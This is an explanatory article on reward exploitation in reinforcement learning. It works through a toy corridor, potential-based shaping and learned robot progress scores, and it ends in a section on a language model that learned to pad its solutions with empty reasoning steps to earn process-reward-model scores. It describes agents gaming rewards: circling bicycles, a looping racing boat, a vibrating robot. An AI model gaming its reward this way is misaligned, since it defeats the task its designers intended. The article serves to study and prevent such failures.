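# How temporal context in rewards and policies affects reward exploitation in reinforcement learning

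## Rewards, memory and what it means to exploit a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns a larger total. The designer chooses the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, and this rule nearly always stands in for something harder to measure. When an agent earns a high total through behaviour the designer did not intend, researchers call this reward exploitation or reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to pick up power-ups instead of following the track.

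Many exploits, including the boat's, rely on repetition. A small act is rewarded every time because the reward depends only on the present moment. Temporal context, which seems like a natural remedy, can mean a reward that depends on earlier events, a policy that remembers them, or training that counts consequences further into the future. The common claim that history stops exploitation is true for some combinations of these changes and false for others. A corridor with three cells is enough to show the difference.

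### A corridor with three cells

The corridor has a checkpoint K at the left end, a starting cell M in the middle and a goal G at the right end. From M the agent can step left or right. From K the only move is back to M, so the trip from M to K and back takes two steps. Stepping into G ends the run.

The state is everything about the present situation that bears on what can happen next; for the moment that is just the cell the agent stands in. The observation is the part of the state that the agent gets to see, and here it sees all of it. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ for each step of delay:

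R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

By a common rule of thumb, which Jamieson gives in a University of Washington lecture, the effective horizon for a discount factor γ is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 steps when γ = 0.95. Rewards much further away than that hardly count.

Suppose the designer wants the agent to pass the checkpoint and then finish. As a first attempt, K pays 1 on every entry and G pays 5. Going straight to G earns 5. Going to K and then to G, which is what the designer had in mind, earns 1 + 5 × 0.95² = 5.51. Shuttling between M and K for ever earns

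1 + 0.9025 + 0.9025² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9025) = 10.26.

That is nearly twice the intended return, and the agent never reaches the goal.

### Memory in the policy leaves the trick in place

An agent that remembered its last visit to K would still shuttle. With a perfect record of the run, a policy earns 10.26 from shuttling and 5.51 from finishing, the same returns it would earn without the record.

This is a case of a general theorem. A reward is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and a policy is memoryless if it depends only on the current observation. When the agent sees the full state and the reward is memoryless, some memoryless policy is optimal. Jamieson remarks on how surprising this is, since the alternatives include policies that act at random, change over time or use the entire past.

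The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* prove the key step by counting visits. For any policy, with memory or without, add up how often it takes action a in state s, and weight each occasion by the discount:

ν(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

The expected return is then the sum of r(s, a) × ν(s, a) over all states and actions, so the order of events affects it only through the discounted counts ν(s, a). We can build a memoryless policy that picks action a in state s with probability ν(s, a) divided by the total count for s. This policy has the same counts as the original, so it has the same return.

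In the corridor, the policy with memory goes to K and then to G. It steps left from M once, at time 0 (weight 1), and right once, at time 2 (weight 0.9025). Its memoryless substitute therefore steps left with probability 1/1.9025, about 0.53, every time it is in M. The substitute sometimes goes straight to G and sometimes visits K four times first, yet it has exactly the same expected return as the policy it replaces, 5.51.

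So memory cannot raise the best return above 10.26, and it does nothing to make shuttling less attractive. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and that training maximizes expected return. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers training for the best of k attempts instead, where memoryless policies can fall short of history-dependent ones by a constant factor. A deadline can also require the policy to know the time. With exactly seven steps and no discounting, the best plan enters K three times and steps into G on the last move, for a total of 8, and the policy can follow it only by tracking the time. Jamieson's lecture adds the time to the state, after which a memoryless policy suffices again. This helps the agent collect more reward but gives it no more incentive to finish.

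### Putting the history into the reward

Changing the reward so that K gives a reward of 1 only on the first entry removes the exploit. Shuttling forever then earns 1 in total, going straight to G still earns 5, and the best plan, going to K and then to G, earns 5.51.

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gave the standard formal treatment of rewards that depend on history. In an ordinary decision process, the reward is a function of the current state. The paper lets both rewards and policies depend on the whole sequence of states so far. For example, an agent can earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand. The paper also distinguishes several meanings of "reward the agent for reaching a goal". Rewarding the agent every time it is in a goal state gives it a reason to stay there or keep coming back. Rewarding it only the first time removes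 that reason. A designer can also reward the agent at most once every k steps, or in every state from the first visit onwards.

In the corridor, that last option makes the reward more open to exploitation than the designer's original, which shows that making a reward depend on history does not prevent exploitation by itself. Suppose every step from the first entry into K onwards gives a reward of 1, and G still adds 5. Going to K and then to G now has a discounted return of 7.37, while moving between K and M forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

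A one-time reward helps because it depends on the relevant part of the history, which is whether the agent has already received the reward. Other remedies for repeated rewards need no record of the history. One is to use a potential, which rewards the agent for the change in a score from one state to the next.

The other half of the problem appears if K gives no reward and G gives 5 only when the agent has already visited K. Entering G still ends the run. The agent can no longer collect reward by returning to K repeatedly, but it now can't tell which way to go from M by looking at the cell. It should step left on its first visit to M and right on its second, and M looks the same both times.

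With one bit of memory, set to 1 on reaching K, the policy goes to K and then to G and earns 5 × 0.9025 = 4.51. Without the bit there are only two deterministic rules for M. "Always left" never reaches the goal. "Always right" reaches it before the checkpoint. Both earn 0. A memoryless policy can still do something by acting at random. If it steps left with probability p each time it is in M, its expected return is

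4.5125 × p(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9025p).

The factor p is the chance of going to K first. The rest of the expression is the chance of then turning right, with a loss for every extra round trip. The expression peaks at 2.62 when p = 0.76. At that value, roughly a quarter of the runs go straight to G and end with no reward.

In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved that a random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than any deterministic memoryless policy and still arbitrarily worse than a policy that observes the state. In their example, two states look identical, and the action that gives a reward of R in one gives −R in the other. A policy that always picks the same action receives R at most once and then −R at every later step. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability averages zero,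 while an agent that could tell the states apart would receive R every time. Both gaps grow with R, which can be arbitrarily large.

### Enlarging the state

Singh and colleagues wrote about hidden states rather than rewards that depend on history, but each problem can be converted into the other. We can see this by adding the bit to the state, which splits the cell M into "M, checkpoint not yet visited" and "M, checkpoint visited", and splits G the same way. K needs only one label, so the corridor grows from three states to five. The reward is memoryless again over these five states: stepping right gives a reward of 5 from "M, visited" and 0 from "M, not yet visited".

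Bacchus and colleagues generalize this by attaching to each state a label that records as much of the past as the reward requires. They prove that a policy on the enlarged problem earns as much as the corresponding history-dependent policy on the original, so an optimal policy for one is optimal for the other, and all the usual methods for memoryless rewards apply. The label can be small. Recording whether the agent has ever been to K takes one bit, whereas recording entire trajectories makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the run. The agent can update the label itself just by tracking which states it passes through.

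This technique is common. For example, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tracks the relevant events with a small automaton and notes that adding the automaton's exact state to the observation makes the problem memoryless.

Whether a reward counts as memoryless therefore depends on what the state includes. This matters in practice if the designer's software keeps the bit and uses it to compute the reward, but the agent's input contains only the cell. The agent then faces Singh's problem of lookalike states, because the reward depends on history that is missing from the policy's input.

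The environment can also depend on history. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows both the next observation and the reward to depend on everything that came before, and *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025) handles the two kinds of dependence with separate mathematical tools. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) includes a small game in which only the environment depends on history. An invisible force drags the agent downwards, so nine out of ten attempts to move up fail. A button switches the force off, and a cookie gives a reward of 1. The reward is simple, but the best policy has to remember whether it has pressed the button. The policy needs memory to do this task well, but that memory doesn't affect whether the reward can be exploited.

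### The four combinations

The corridor's numbers fall into a small table. Each cell gives the best policy of its kind and that policy's expected return.

| Reward | Memoryless policy | Policy with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless: K pays on every entry | shuttles for ever: 10.26 | shuttles for ever: 10.26 |
| History-dependent: K pays once | steps left a third of the time: 5.10 | K, then G: 5.51 |
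| History-dependent: G pays only after K | steps left three quarters of the time: 2.62 | K, then G: 4.51 |

By the theorem, the two columns are identical when the reward is memoryless and the agent observes the full state. Giving an agent more memory in this setting therefore won't stop it from repeatedly collecting a checkpoint's reward.

The combination people most often misjudge is a history-dependent reward with a memoryless policy. The exploit disappears in both lower rows even though the policy remembers nothing, because an agent can stop exploiting K without knowing why K stopped giving reward. But the agent performs worse. When K gives reward only once, the loss is mild (5.10 against 5.51), because a policy that ignores K already gets 5. When the checkpoint is compulsory, the agent loses more than two fifths of the achievable return, and a deterministic policy gets nothing.

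The trick is removed and the intended behaviour is achieved in full only when the reward depends on history and the policy can use the relevant part of that history. That part can be very small. In this corridor, the previous cell works as well as the bit, because an agent in M has either just come from K or just started. In a longer corridor, a record of recent cells would have to grow with the distance from K, but a single bit would still be enough.

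The lower rows do not hold for all history-dependent rewards. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) describe tasks that add up ordinary step-by-step rewards and give the total at the end. That total depends on the entire run, but the best policy needs no memory, because the right action in each state is the same as if each reward had been given immediately. They prove only that the number of recent steps an optimal policy needs to remember is at most the number that the reward or the environment depends on, whichever is larger.

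### Three changes that go by one name

"Adding history" can mean changing the reward or changing what the policy sees. People use much the same words for a third change, lengthening the stretch of future that training takes into account, which can be done without altering memory.

Ni and colleagues define a separate measure for each. Reward memory length is the smallest number of recent steps needed to predict the current reward as well as the full history does. Policy memory length is the number of recent steps that the agent's choice of action depends on. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward, and its length is the number of future steps whose rewards must be added up before the best action has a higher total than the others. A task can be long on one measure and short on another. In their Passive T-Maze, the agent has to recall something it saw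 up to 1,500 steps ago, but the right choice earns more reward immediately. In a delayed version of the game Catch, a good player needs only the current observation, but the reward for a good move can arrive hundreds of steps later.

Their experiments suggest that memory and long-term credit assignment are separate abilities in practice too. Agents built on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, handled the 1,500-step memory task, but using Transformers did not improve long-term credit assignment.

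In the corridor where K gives a reward on every entry, the credit assignment length is 13. Stepping right from M earns 5 immediately, while stepping left and then shuttling earns 1 per visit to K. With γ = 0.95, the discounted return from shuttling exceeds 5 only at the seventh visit, on the thirteenth step. Because the exploit depends on later rewards, lowering γ can remove it. With γ = 0.89, shuttling earns 4.81, visiting K and then G earns 4.96, and going straight to G earns 5. The agent stops shuttling, but it also stops visiting the checkpoint K, which the designer wanted it to visit. A short horizon can therefore suppress slow intended behavior along with slow exploits. Similarly, when G gives a reward only after a visit to K, a learner that counts only the immediate reward has no reason to take the first step left, however good its memory.

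Changing what the policy sees can also mean two different things. The designer can give the agent a correct record, such as the bit for K, or the agent can keep its own record. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, gave the agent extra actions that set and clear bits, and included those bits in its observation. A single bit of this kind is enough in principle to solve the game with the invisible force, but Toro Icarte and colleagues found that two standard learning algorithms could not reliably learn to use it. An agent that writes "force off" before touching the button then acts as if the force were off, and training becomes unstable. Memory worked much better when it could store only observations the agent had actually made. The 4.51 in the table is what a policy with memory can earn, but a given training run may not find that policy.

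### Exploiting a reward and failing to learn a task

Skalse and colleagues give reward hacking a formal definition. Take two reward functions, the one the designer wrote (the proxy) and the one that expresses what the designer wants (the true reward), and write J for a policy's expected return. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

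In words, some change of behaviour looks like progress by the written reward and is a step backwards by the real one. In the corridor, let the proxy pay on every entry into K, and let the true reward pay for the first entry only. Moving from "K, then G" to shuttling raises the proxy return from 5.51 to 10.26 and lowers the true return from 5.51 to 1. (Their definition assumes memoryless rewards. With the bit in the state, both of these qualify.)

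By this standard, hardly any proxy is safe. Skalse and colleagues show that if every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is safe only when it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or when one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. A reward that includes the right history is still a proxy. Giving K only once stops the agent from shuttling back and forth to collect it again, but it doesn't fix other differences between what the designer wrote and what the designer wants. A separate limit is that no memoryless reward over the original states can express certain aims.

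A low true return does not prove exploitation, however. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, take up the coffee example again, with a robot that should bring coffee only on request, and suppose that its state does not record whether a request is outstanding. Depending on how often people ask and how much trouble it is to make coffee, the robot may learn to make it all the time, or never. Either habit is useless to the people in the office. But the robot has failed to learn the task rather than exploited the reward, because it earns less of the written reward than it could.

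In the corridor, an agent that walks back and forth between M and K forever is exploiting its reward if K gives a reward on every entry, since its return is 10.26. If G gives a reward only after the agent has visited K, the same walk has a return of 0 and the agent is stuck. We can tell the two cases apart by comparing the walk's return under the reward as written with the return of the intended behaviour, but not by watching the agent. The exploiting agent needs a different reward, while the stuck agent needs to see the bit or needs better training.

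An agent can also appear to behave well because it has failed to learn how to exploit the reward. If K gives a reward on every entry, a weak learner may still go straight to G for 5, without discovering that it could get 10.26, and its designer may well conclude that the reward is sound. Skalse and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not optimal even for the proxy, and that better optimisation can then change the behaviour abruptly. They cite Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that had been a standard test for years. Under stronger optimisation, it began cartwheeling and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

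## The bicycle that rode in circles: paying for progress instead of position

The corridor exploit is invented, but agents in real experiments have done much the same thing. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To guide it, they added a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, which "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

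Circling earned reward because the bicycle was rewarded for moving towards the goal and not penalised for moving away. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, each metre of approach earns 1, and later rewards count in full. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer during half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other half, so each lap earns 40. After 25 laps, or about three kilometres, it has earned as much for approaching the goal as it would have by riding all the way there, and it can keep earning more by continuing to circle.

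David Andre and Astro Teller had a similar problem with a football-playing robot. Possession matters in football, so they rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the racing boat that Skalse and colleagues use as their example. The boat comes from the game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for completing it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

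In all three cases, the agent can return to where it started with more reward than before, and then repeat the loop.

### Charging for the way back

Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to a row of four positions with a goal just past the right-hand end. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and the step into the goal gives 100. Riding straight to the goal from the far left therefore gives 100 − 3 = 97. If every step to the right between positions gives an extra 3, a step right gives 2, a step left still gives −1, and each round trip adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough gets more reward than one that goes straight to the goal.

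The remedy is to give each position a score, its potential Φ, and to add the change in that score to the reward. Klassen's potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, and 9 for the goal. A step right still brings 3 extra, but a step left now costs 3 extra. A round trip comes to

(−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2,

which is what it cost before anybody added anything. The direct ride earns 106 instead of 97, and every other route from the far left to the goal also gains exactly 9.

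With discounting, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ takes the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a reward of this form does not change the optimal policies, whatever the potential. They traced several well-known bugs of this period to extra rewards that do not have this form.

In the corridor, where γ = 0.95, we can give K a potential of 1 and the other cells a potential of 0, instead of rewarding every entry into K with 1. Stepping into K then earns 0.95. Stepping back out earns −1, which is discounted to −0.95 because it comes one step later. The two rewards cancel, so shuttling in and out of K forever earns nothing, while going straight to G earns 5.

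However, going to K and then to G earns 4.51, so the agent now skips the checkpoint. A potential can't make the detour worthwhile because it doesn't change which route is best under the underlying reward. With a reward of 5 for reaching G, that is the shortest route.

### Why the terms cancel

To prove the result, write out the extra reward along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

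The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The same argument works from any later state, so the ranking of actions in each state doesn't change either. Klassen points out that the shift applies to every policy, including bad ones, so a nearly optimal policy for the altered reward is also nearly optimal for the original.

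With discounting, a loop can show a profit without being an exploit. Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, and let the bicycle stand still 100 metres away. Each step then earns

0.95 × (−100) − (−100) = 5.

A rider who stands still forever collects a total of 5/0.05 = 100 in extra reward. A rider who reaches the goal, where the potential is 0, collects the same total however long the ride takes, and also gets the reward for arriving.

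The extra reward depends on two adjacent states, so it is still memoryless, and the policy needs no record of the past. Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward also compared adjacent states, since it had to depend on whether the bicycle was getting closer. Subtracting as much reward for moving away as the agent gained by approaching is therefore what prevents circling, rather than the comparison itself.

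The theorem covers which policies are best, but not how fast an agent finds them. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what ought to be the ideal potential, the best return achievable from each state. With this potential, every optimal step earns 0 and every other step earns less. On a 25-by-25 grid, a learner that began with all its estimates at 0 converged quickly, while learners that began at −1 or at 1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps.

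Discounting can also make the shaping reward for a small improvement negative. With γ = 0.95 and a current potential of 0.9, a step has to raise the potential by more than 0.047 for its reward to be positive. The return over the whole run is still correct, but an agent early in training may avoid a useful step.

### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any reward change that doesn't have the potential form may produce suboptimal policies, unless it only multiplies all rewards by a positive constant.

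Suppose there is no discounting, and the extra rewards add up to 3 along one route from A to B and to 1 along another. No potential function Φ can produce these totals, because it would add Φ(B) − Φ(A) to both routes. We can then construct an environment where the second route is better by 1 under the original reward, but the extra rewards make the first route better by 1.

The form is therefore necessary for a guarantee that covers every environment. In a particular environment, another kind of bonus may be harmless or helpful. For example, the corridor's one-time reward for K makes the detour worthwhile.

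A potential can also act like a one-time bonus if the state records what the agent has already done. Klassen describes an experiment from the 1999 paper in which an agent on a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The state includes the number of flags collected so far, n, and the potential is

−((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t,

where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. It starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag. The agent can't put a flag back, so it can collect each rise only once.

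### One-time bonuses in rewards written by language models

Designers often prefer milestone bonuses to potentials because bonuses are easier to write, and language models that write reward functions tend to produce them too. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions in Python for small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal.

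One of the generated reward functions gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned 1, the most that this family of grid worlds gives for reaching the goal. The agent collected a high total by walking in circles and solved the task about 5 per cent of the time.

The setup gives each reward function a small memory that lasts until the end of the episode, so a function can give the bonus for the key only once. The agent itself observes only a 7-by-7 patch of cells.

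Wang and colleagues argue that a one-time bonus stops reward from accumulating but can still change which route the agent prefers, whereas a bonus on every step favours long runs and late finishes. They argue this from theory and did not test it by training agents on one-time and repeated bonuses that were otherwise identical. They did find that revising the reward functions helped. On DoorKey-8×8, agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time with no extra reward, 58.3 per cent with the language model's first reward function and 97.6 per cent after up to three revisions, each based on a short training run.

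Much of that gain seems to have come from telling the language model about common mistakes. When the first attempt and the revision used the same instructions, none of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The automatic check for exploitation, which looked for high reward with low success, also produced false alarms. In a small rerun on another task, success rose from 71 to 100 per cent when the check was removed.

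### The end of a run

The cancellation leaves one term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where the run ends. Müller and Kudenko explain that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before it, but nothing subtracts the potential added by the last step. They therefore require the potential to be zero in every state where a run can end, including the state where a time limit cuts the run off.

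Shaping rewards can favor failure over success if final states have nonzero potential. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing its task, which would take 40 more steps, but it could also make a mistake now that ends the run in a state with a potential of 0.9. Let γ be 0.95, let the finished state have a potential of 1, and leave out −Φ(s₀), which is the same either way. The mistake earns 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86, while finishing earns 0.26 because discounting shrinks both the late reward and the final potential. If we set the potential to zero in both final states, the mistake earns 0 and finishing earns 0.14.

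Klassen's goal has a potential of 9, which breaks the rule. This does no harm because his example has no discounting and only one way to end, so every run that starts in the same place gains the same amount.

When the final potential is zero, the last step before success earns the reward for finishing minus the potential of the state before it. If that potential is too high, the agent loses reward when it succeeds. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) avoid this by keeping the potential below 0.9 when finishing gives a reward of 1. They train the potential on a small vision-language model's judgements about which of two images is closer to the goal. They can tolerate a model that often misjudges the images because the potential can't change which policies are best. The model's errors should slow learning without making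 the final policy worse.

### Learned progress scores on robots

Much of this method's use is now in robotics. A reward of 1 for completing a task gives a robot little to learn from, and people can rarely write a formula for progress on a task like folding a shirt. Researchers therefore train a model to estimate progress from camera images and use the estimate as the potential.

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people, divided into 35 million samples. The model receives a description of the task and images from several cameras of the start, the goal, and the scene before and after some interval. It estimates the relative change in progress between those last two. Forward movement counts as a fraction of the distance still to go, so a change from 0.6 to 0.8 is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Backward movement counts as a fraction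 of the distance already covered, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is −0.5. Applying these estimates in sequence always gives a progress score between 0 and 1.

Small errors would build up over a long run if the system only added one change to the next, so it averages three estimates of progress: one built up step by step, one measured from the start and one measured back from the goal. An optional check compares the estimates from the start and the goal and gives less weight to an update when they disagree, which tends to happen in scenes unlike the training data.

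The robot receives a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus 1 for completing the task. Tan and colleagues adapt the model to a new task using a single human demonstration. They report the following success rates, with the number of attempts needed to reach 80 per cent of the final rate.

| Training method | 10 simulated tasks | 8 real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | 9.8% |
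| Reward for completion only | 79.9% (560 attempts) | 68.0% (183 attempts) |
| Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% (395 attempts) | 95.2% (150 attempts) |

In simulation, the progress score mostly saved time, as we would expect from the theorem. The large difference in final success on real robots is harder to interpret because the two reinforcement learning systems used different training algorithms as well as different rewards.

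The guarantee also doesn't protect against errors in the completion reward. This system gives that reward when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so the same learned model supplies both the potential and the completion reward. If the model scores a badly seated plug as finished, the optimal policy under that reward is to leave the plug badly seated.

### Does stalling pay?

Tan and colleagues give a further reason for including γ in the formula. Suppose the robot earned the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while training still discounted later rewards. They show that its return would be

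−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The sum in the brackets counts the score again at every step. They conclude that the robot would do best to reach a high score and stay there, collecting reward without completing the task. They call this the semantic trap.

The formula is correct, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. A robot that stalls earns Φ − Φ = 0 per step. If it reaches progress 0.9 in one step and stays there forever, its return is 0.9 − Φ(s₀). Finishing in one step instead gives a higher return, 1 − Φ(s₀), even before we add the completion reward.

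The bracketed sum gives a different impression because it describes a run that never ends. For a run of T steps, the paper's derivation has another term, γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T), which vanishes only as T goes to infinity. This term equals the total reward for holding the final score forever, so a robot loses nothing by stopping when it finishes.

Stalling becomes attractive under further assumptions, such as a risky last stage. Suppose a robot at 0.9 can try to finish, but failure drops it to 0.2 permanently. If it is rewarded for plain differences in progress, with no reward for completion, it gains 0.1 by succeeding and loses 0.7 by failing, so it should try only if its chance of success is above 87.5 per cent. A completion reward of 1 lowers that threshold to 39 per cent. If γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) then replaces the plain differences, with a final potential of zero, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile,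 as it would with the completion reward alone.

The robot may also have to go backwards first, for example by pulling a crooked plug out before pushing it in straight. Suppose progress falls from 0.9 to 0.6 now and reaches 1 some steps later. With γ = 0.95 and plain differences, stalling is better if the repair takes six steps or more, because the immediate loss of 0.3 then outweighs the discounted gain of 0.4. With a completion reward of 1, stalling is better only if the repair takes more than 30 steps.

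Rewarding the score itself at every step would create the trap even without these assumptions. Stalling at 0.9 would earn 0.9/0.05 = 18, while finishing immediately and ending the run would earn 1, or 2 with the completion reward.

Tan and colleagues are right that plain differences can change the optimal policy, but their explanation works only if the task involves a risk, a detour or something similar. They mention risk, and their experiment fits that explanation. On three real tasks, success fell from 85.0 to 41.3 per cent when they removed the policy-preserving form, and they report that the robots reached "good-enough" states and stopped. When a task requires inserting parts precisely, a failed attempt can undo earlier work. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of risk from other possible causes, such as errors in the learned score near the goal.

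### Scores that fall when the robot drops the cup

Subtracting reward for lost progress only helps if the progress score falls when the robot loses progress. Many progress models learn from videos of successful demonstrations, where each frame's label is the fraction of the video elapsed. The halfway point is labeled 0.5, and progress always rises. A robot in training drops things and gets stuck, and a model trained only on successes may give it a rising score when this happens.

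Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, address this with recordings of failures. The fraction of a task that remains after a robot drops a cup is hard to estimate, but progress is clearly lower just after the drop than just before it. They therefore label such recordings with comparisons instead of numbers. For example, if the robot drops the cup and then recovers, the model's score must be lower during the drop than before it or after the recovery. The elapsed-time labels from successful runs still set the overall scale.

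The labels come from about 100,000 recordings of real robots. A language model and human annotators labelled the events independently, and on one set of 8,146 recordings they agreed on the main category 87.56 per cent of the time. The progress model uses a short history of images to distinguish a stall from an advance. Its score serves as the potential Φ in the reward term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ set to zero in terminal states. The cancellation still works when the score depends on recent history, because the proof only requires Φ to have one value at each moment.

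Both kinds of label were necessary. On four simulated tasks, Nie and colleagues found that the success rate, averaged over training, was 36.7 per cent with both kinds of label and 19.6 per cent with elapsed time alone. A model trained further on comparisons alone got the most comparisons right, 58.86 per cent in recordings where the robot never recovered, but its scores varied by only 0.0021 within a recording. A potential that flat gives the robot almost no guidance. The combined model kept a range of 0.51 but got 54.47 per cent of the comparisons right, so it still misses many of the failures it was built to detect.

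On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, the comparison with other rewards came out as follows.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Robo-Dopamine did no better than the completion reward in two of the four groups, a much weaker result than its developers reported. The comparison isn't quite even, because Event2Reward used 200 recordings to adapt to each group, while Robo-Dopamine followed its own procedure and used one demonstration per task.

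Nie and colleagues also trained real robots for 30 minutes per task. With Event2Reward, success averaged 60.0 per cent on three insertion tasks and 90.0 per cent on three handling tasks, 36.7 and 23.3 percentage points higher than with the completion reward alone. These averages are based on three training runs per task.

### Rewards that depend on the order of frames

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiTaR, which learns from videos how a task normally unfolds, without progress labels. It uses the recent frames and the instruction to predict a compressed description of the current clip, then scores how well the clip matches that prediction. The reward is the change in this score over a short interval. The reward therefore depends on recent history, while the policy in their formulation chooses its action from the current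 observation.

In the tests, rewarding the change in the score worked better than rewarding the score itself on several tasks, and about equally well on one. Removing the history from the reward slowed learning and left the agent making little progress on a handle-pulling task.

But DiTaR's reward uses plain differences rather than Ng's form, and Li and colleagues subtract the average reward and rescale the result before training. Subtracting a constant at every step can favor shorter or longer runs, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. Li and colleagues also keep the environment's own reward.

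They then tested whether rewards learned from video respond to the order of events. They changed the order of expert recordings in three ways, by shuffling neighbouring frames, shifting frames by up to two positions, and shuffling whole chunks. The individual images stayed the same, but a reward that depends on how the task unfolds should fall. They compared DiTaR with VIPER, which uses the likelihood of the frames under a video-prediction model, Diffusion Reward, which uses a video diffusion model, and ReWiND, which estimates progress. The table gives the change in reward, first for simulated tasks and then for real videos.

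| Disturbance | DiTaR | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring frames shuffled | −22.2% / −3.2% | −10.2% / −10.0% | −0.6% / +0.1% | +0.1% / +0.2% |
| Frames shifted in time | −19.1% / −4.2% | −4.7% / −5.5% | −0.3% / −0.2% | +1.5% / +0.6% |
| Chunks shuffled | −28.9% / −7.0% | −9.3% / −11.8% | +0.5% / −1.6% | −15.9% / +19.1% |

Diffusion Reward hardly reacted to the change in order, although it also receives a history of frames. Giving a reward model past frames therefore doesn't ensure that its output depends on them. ReWiND's reward rose by 19.1 per cent when the chunks of a real video were out of order. DiTaR reacted most strongly in simulation but less than VIPER on real videos. VIPER was sensitive to order but still wasn't a good reward. Agents trained with it on the simulated MetaWorld tasks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 56.8 per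 cent with no learned reward and 94.3 per cent with DiTaR.

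## A language model that repeated its reasoning steps

The policy of a language model solving a mathematics problem in writing has a complete record of the run, because its input for each new word includes everything written so far. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained such models with a reward that also used the complete record. One model still learned to collect reward by adding empty steps.

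The simplest reward for the task is a success reward, which the model receives at the end if its final answer is correct. It doesn't show where a failed solution went wrong, so Gao and colleagues added scores from a process reward model. This is a second language model that reads the question and the solution up to step k, then gives that step a score s(k) between 0 and 1. With the weights they used, a solution of K steps earns

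5 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + s(1) + s(2) + … + s(K),

less a penalty for drifting away from the untrained model.

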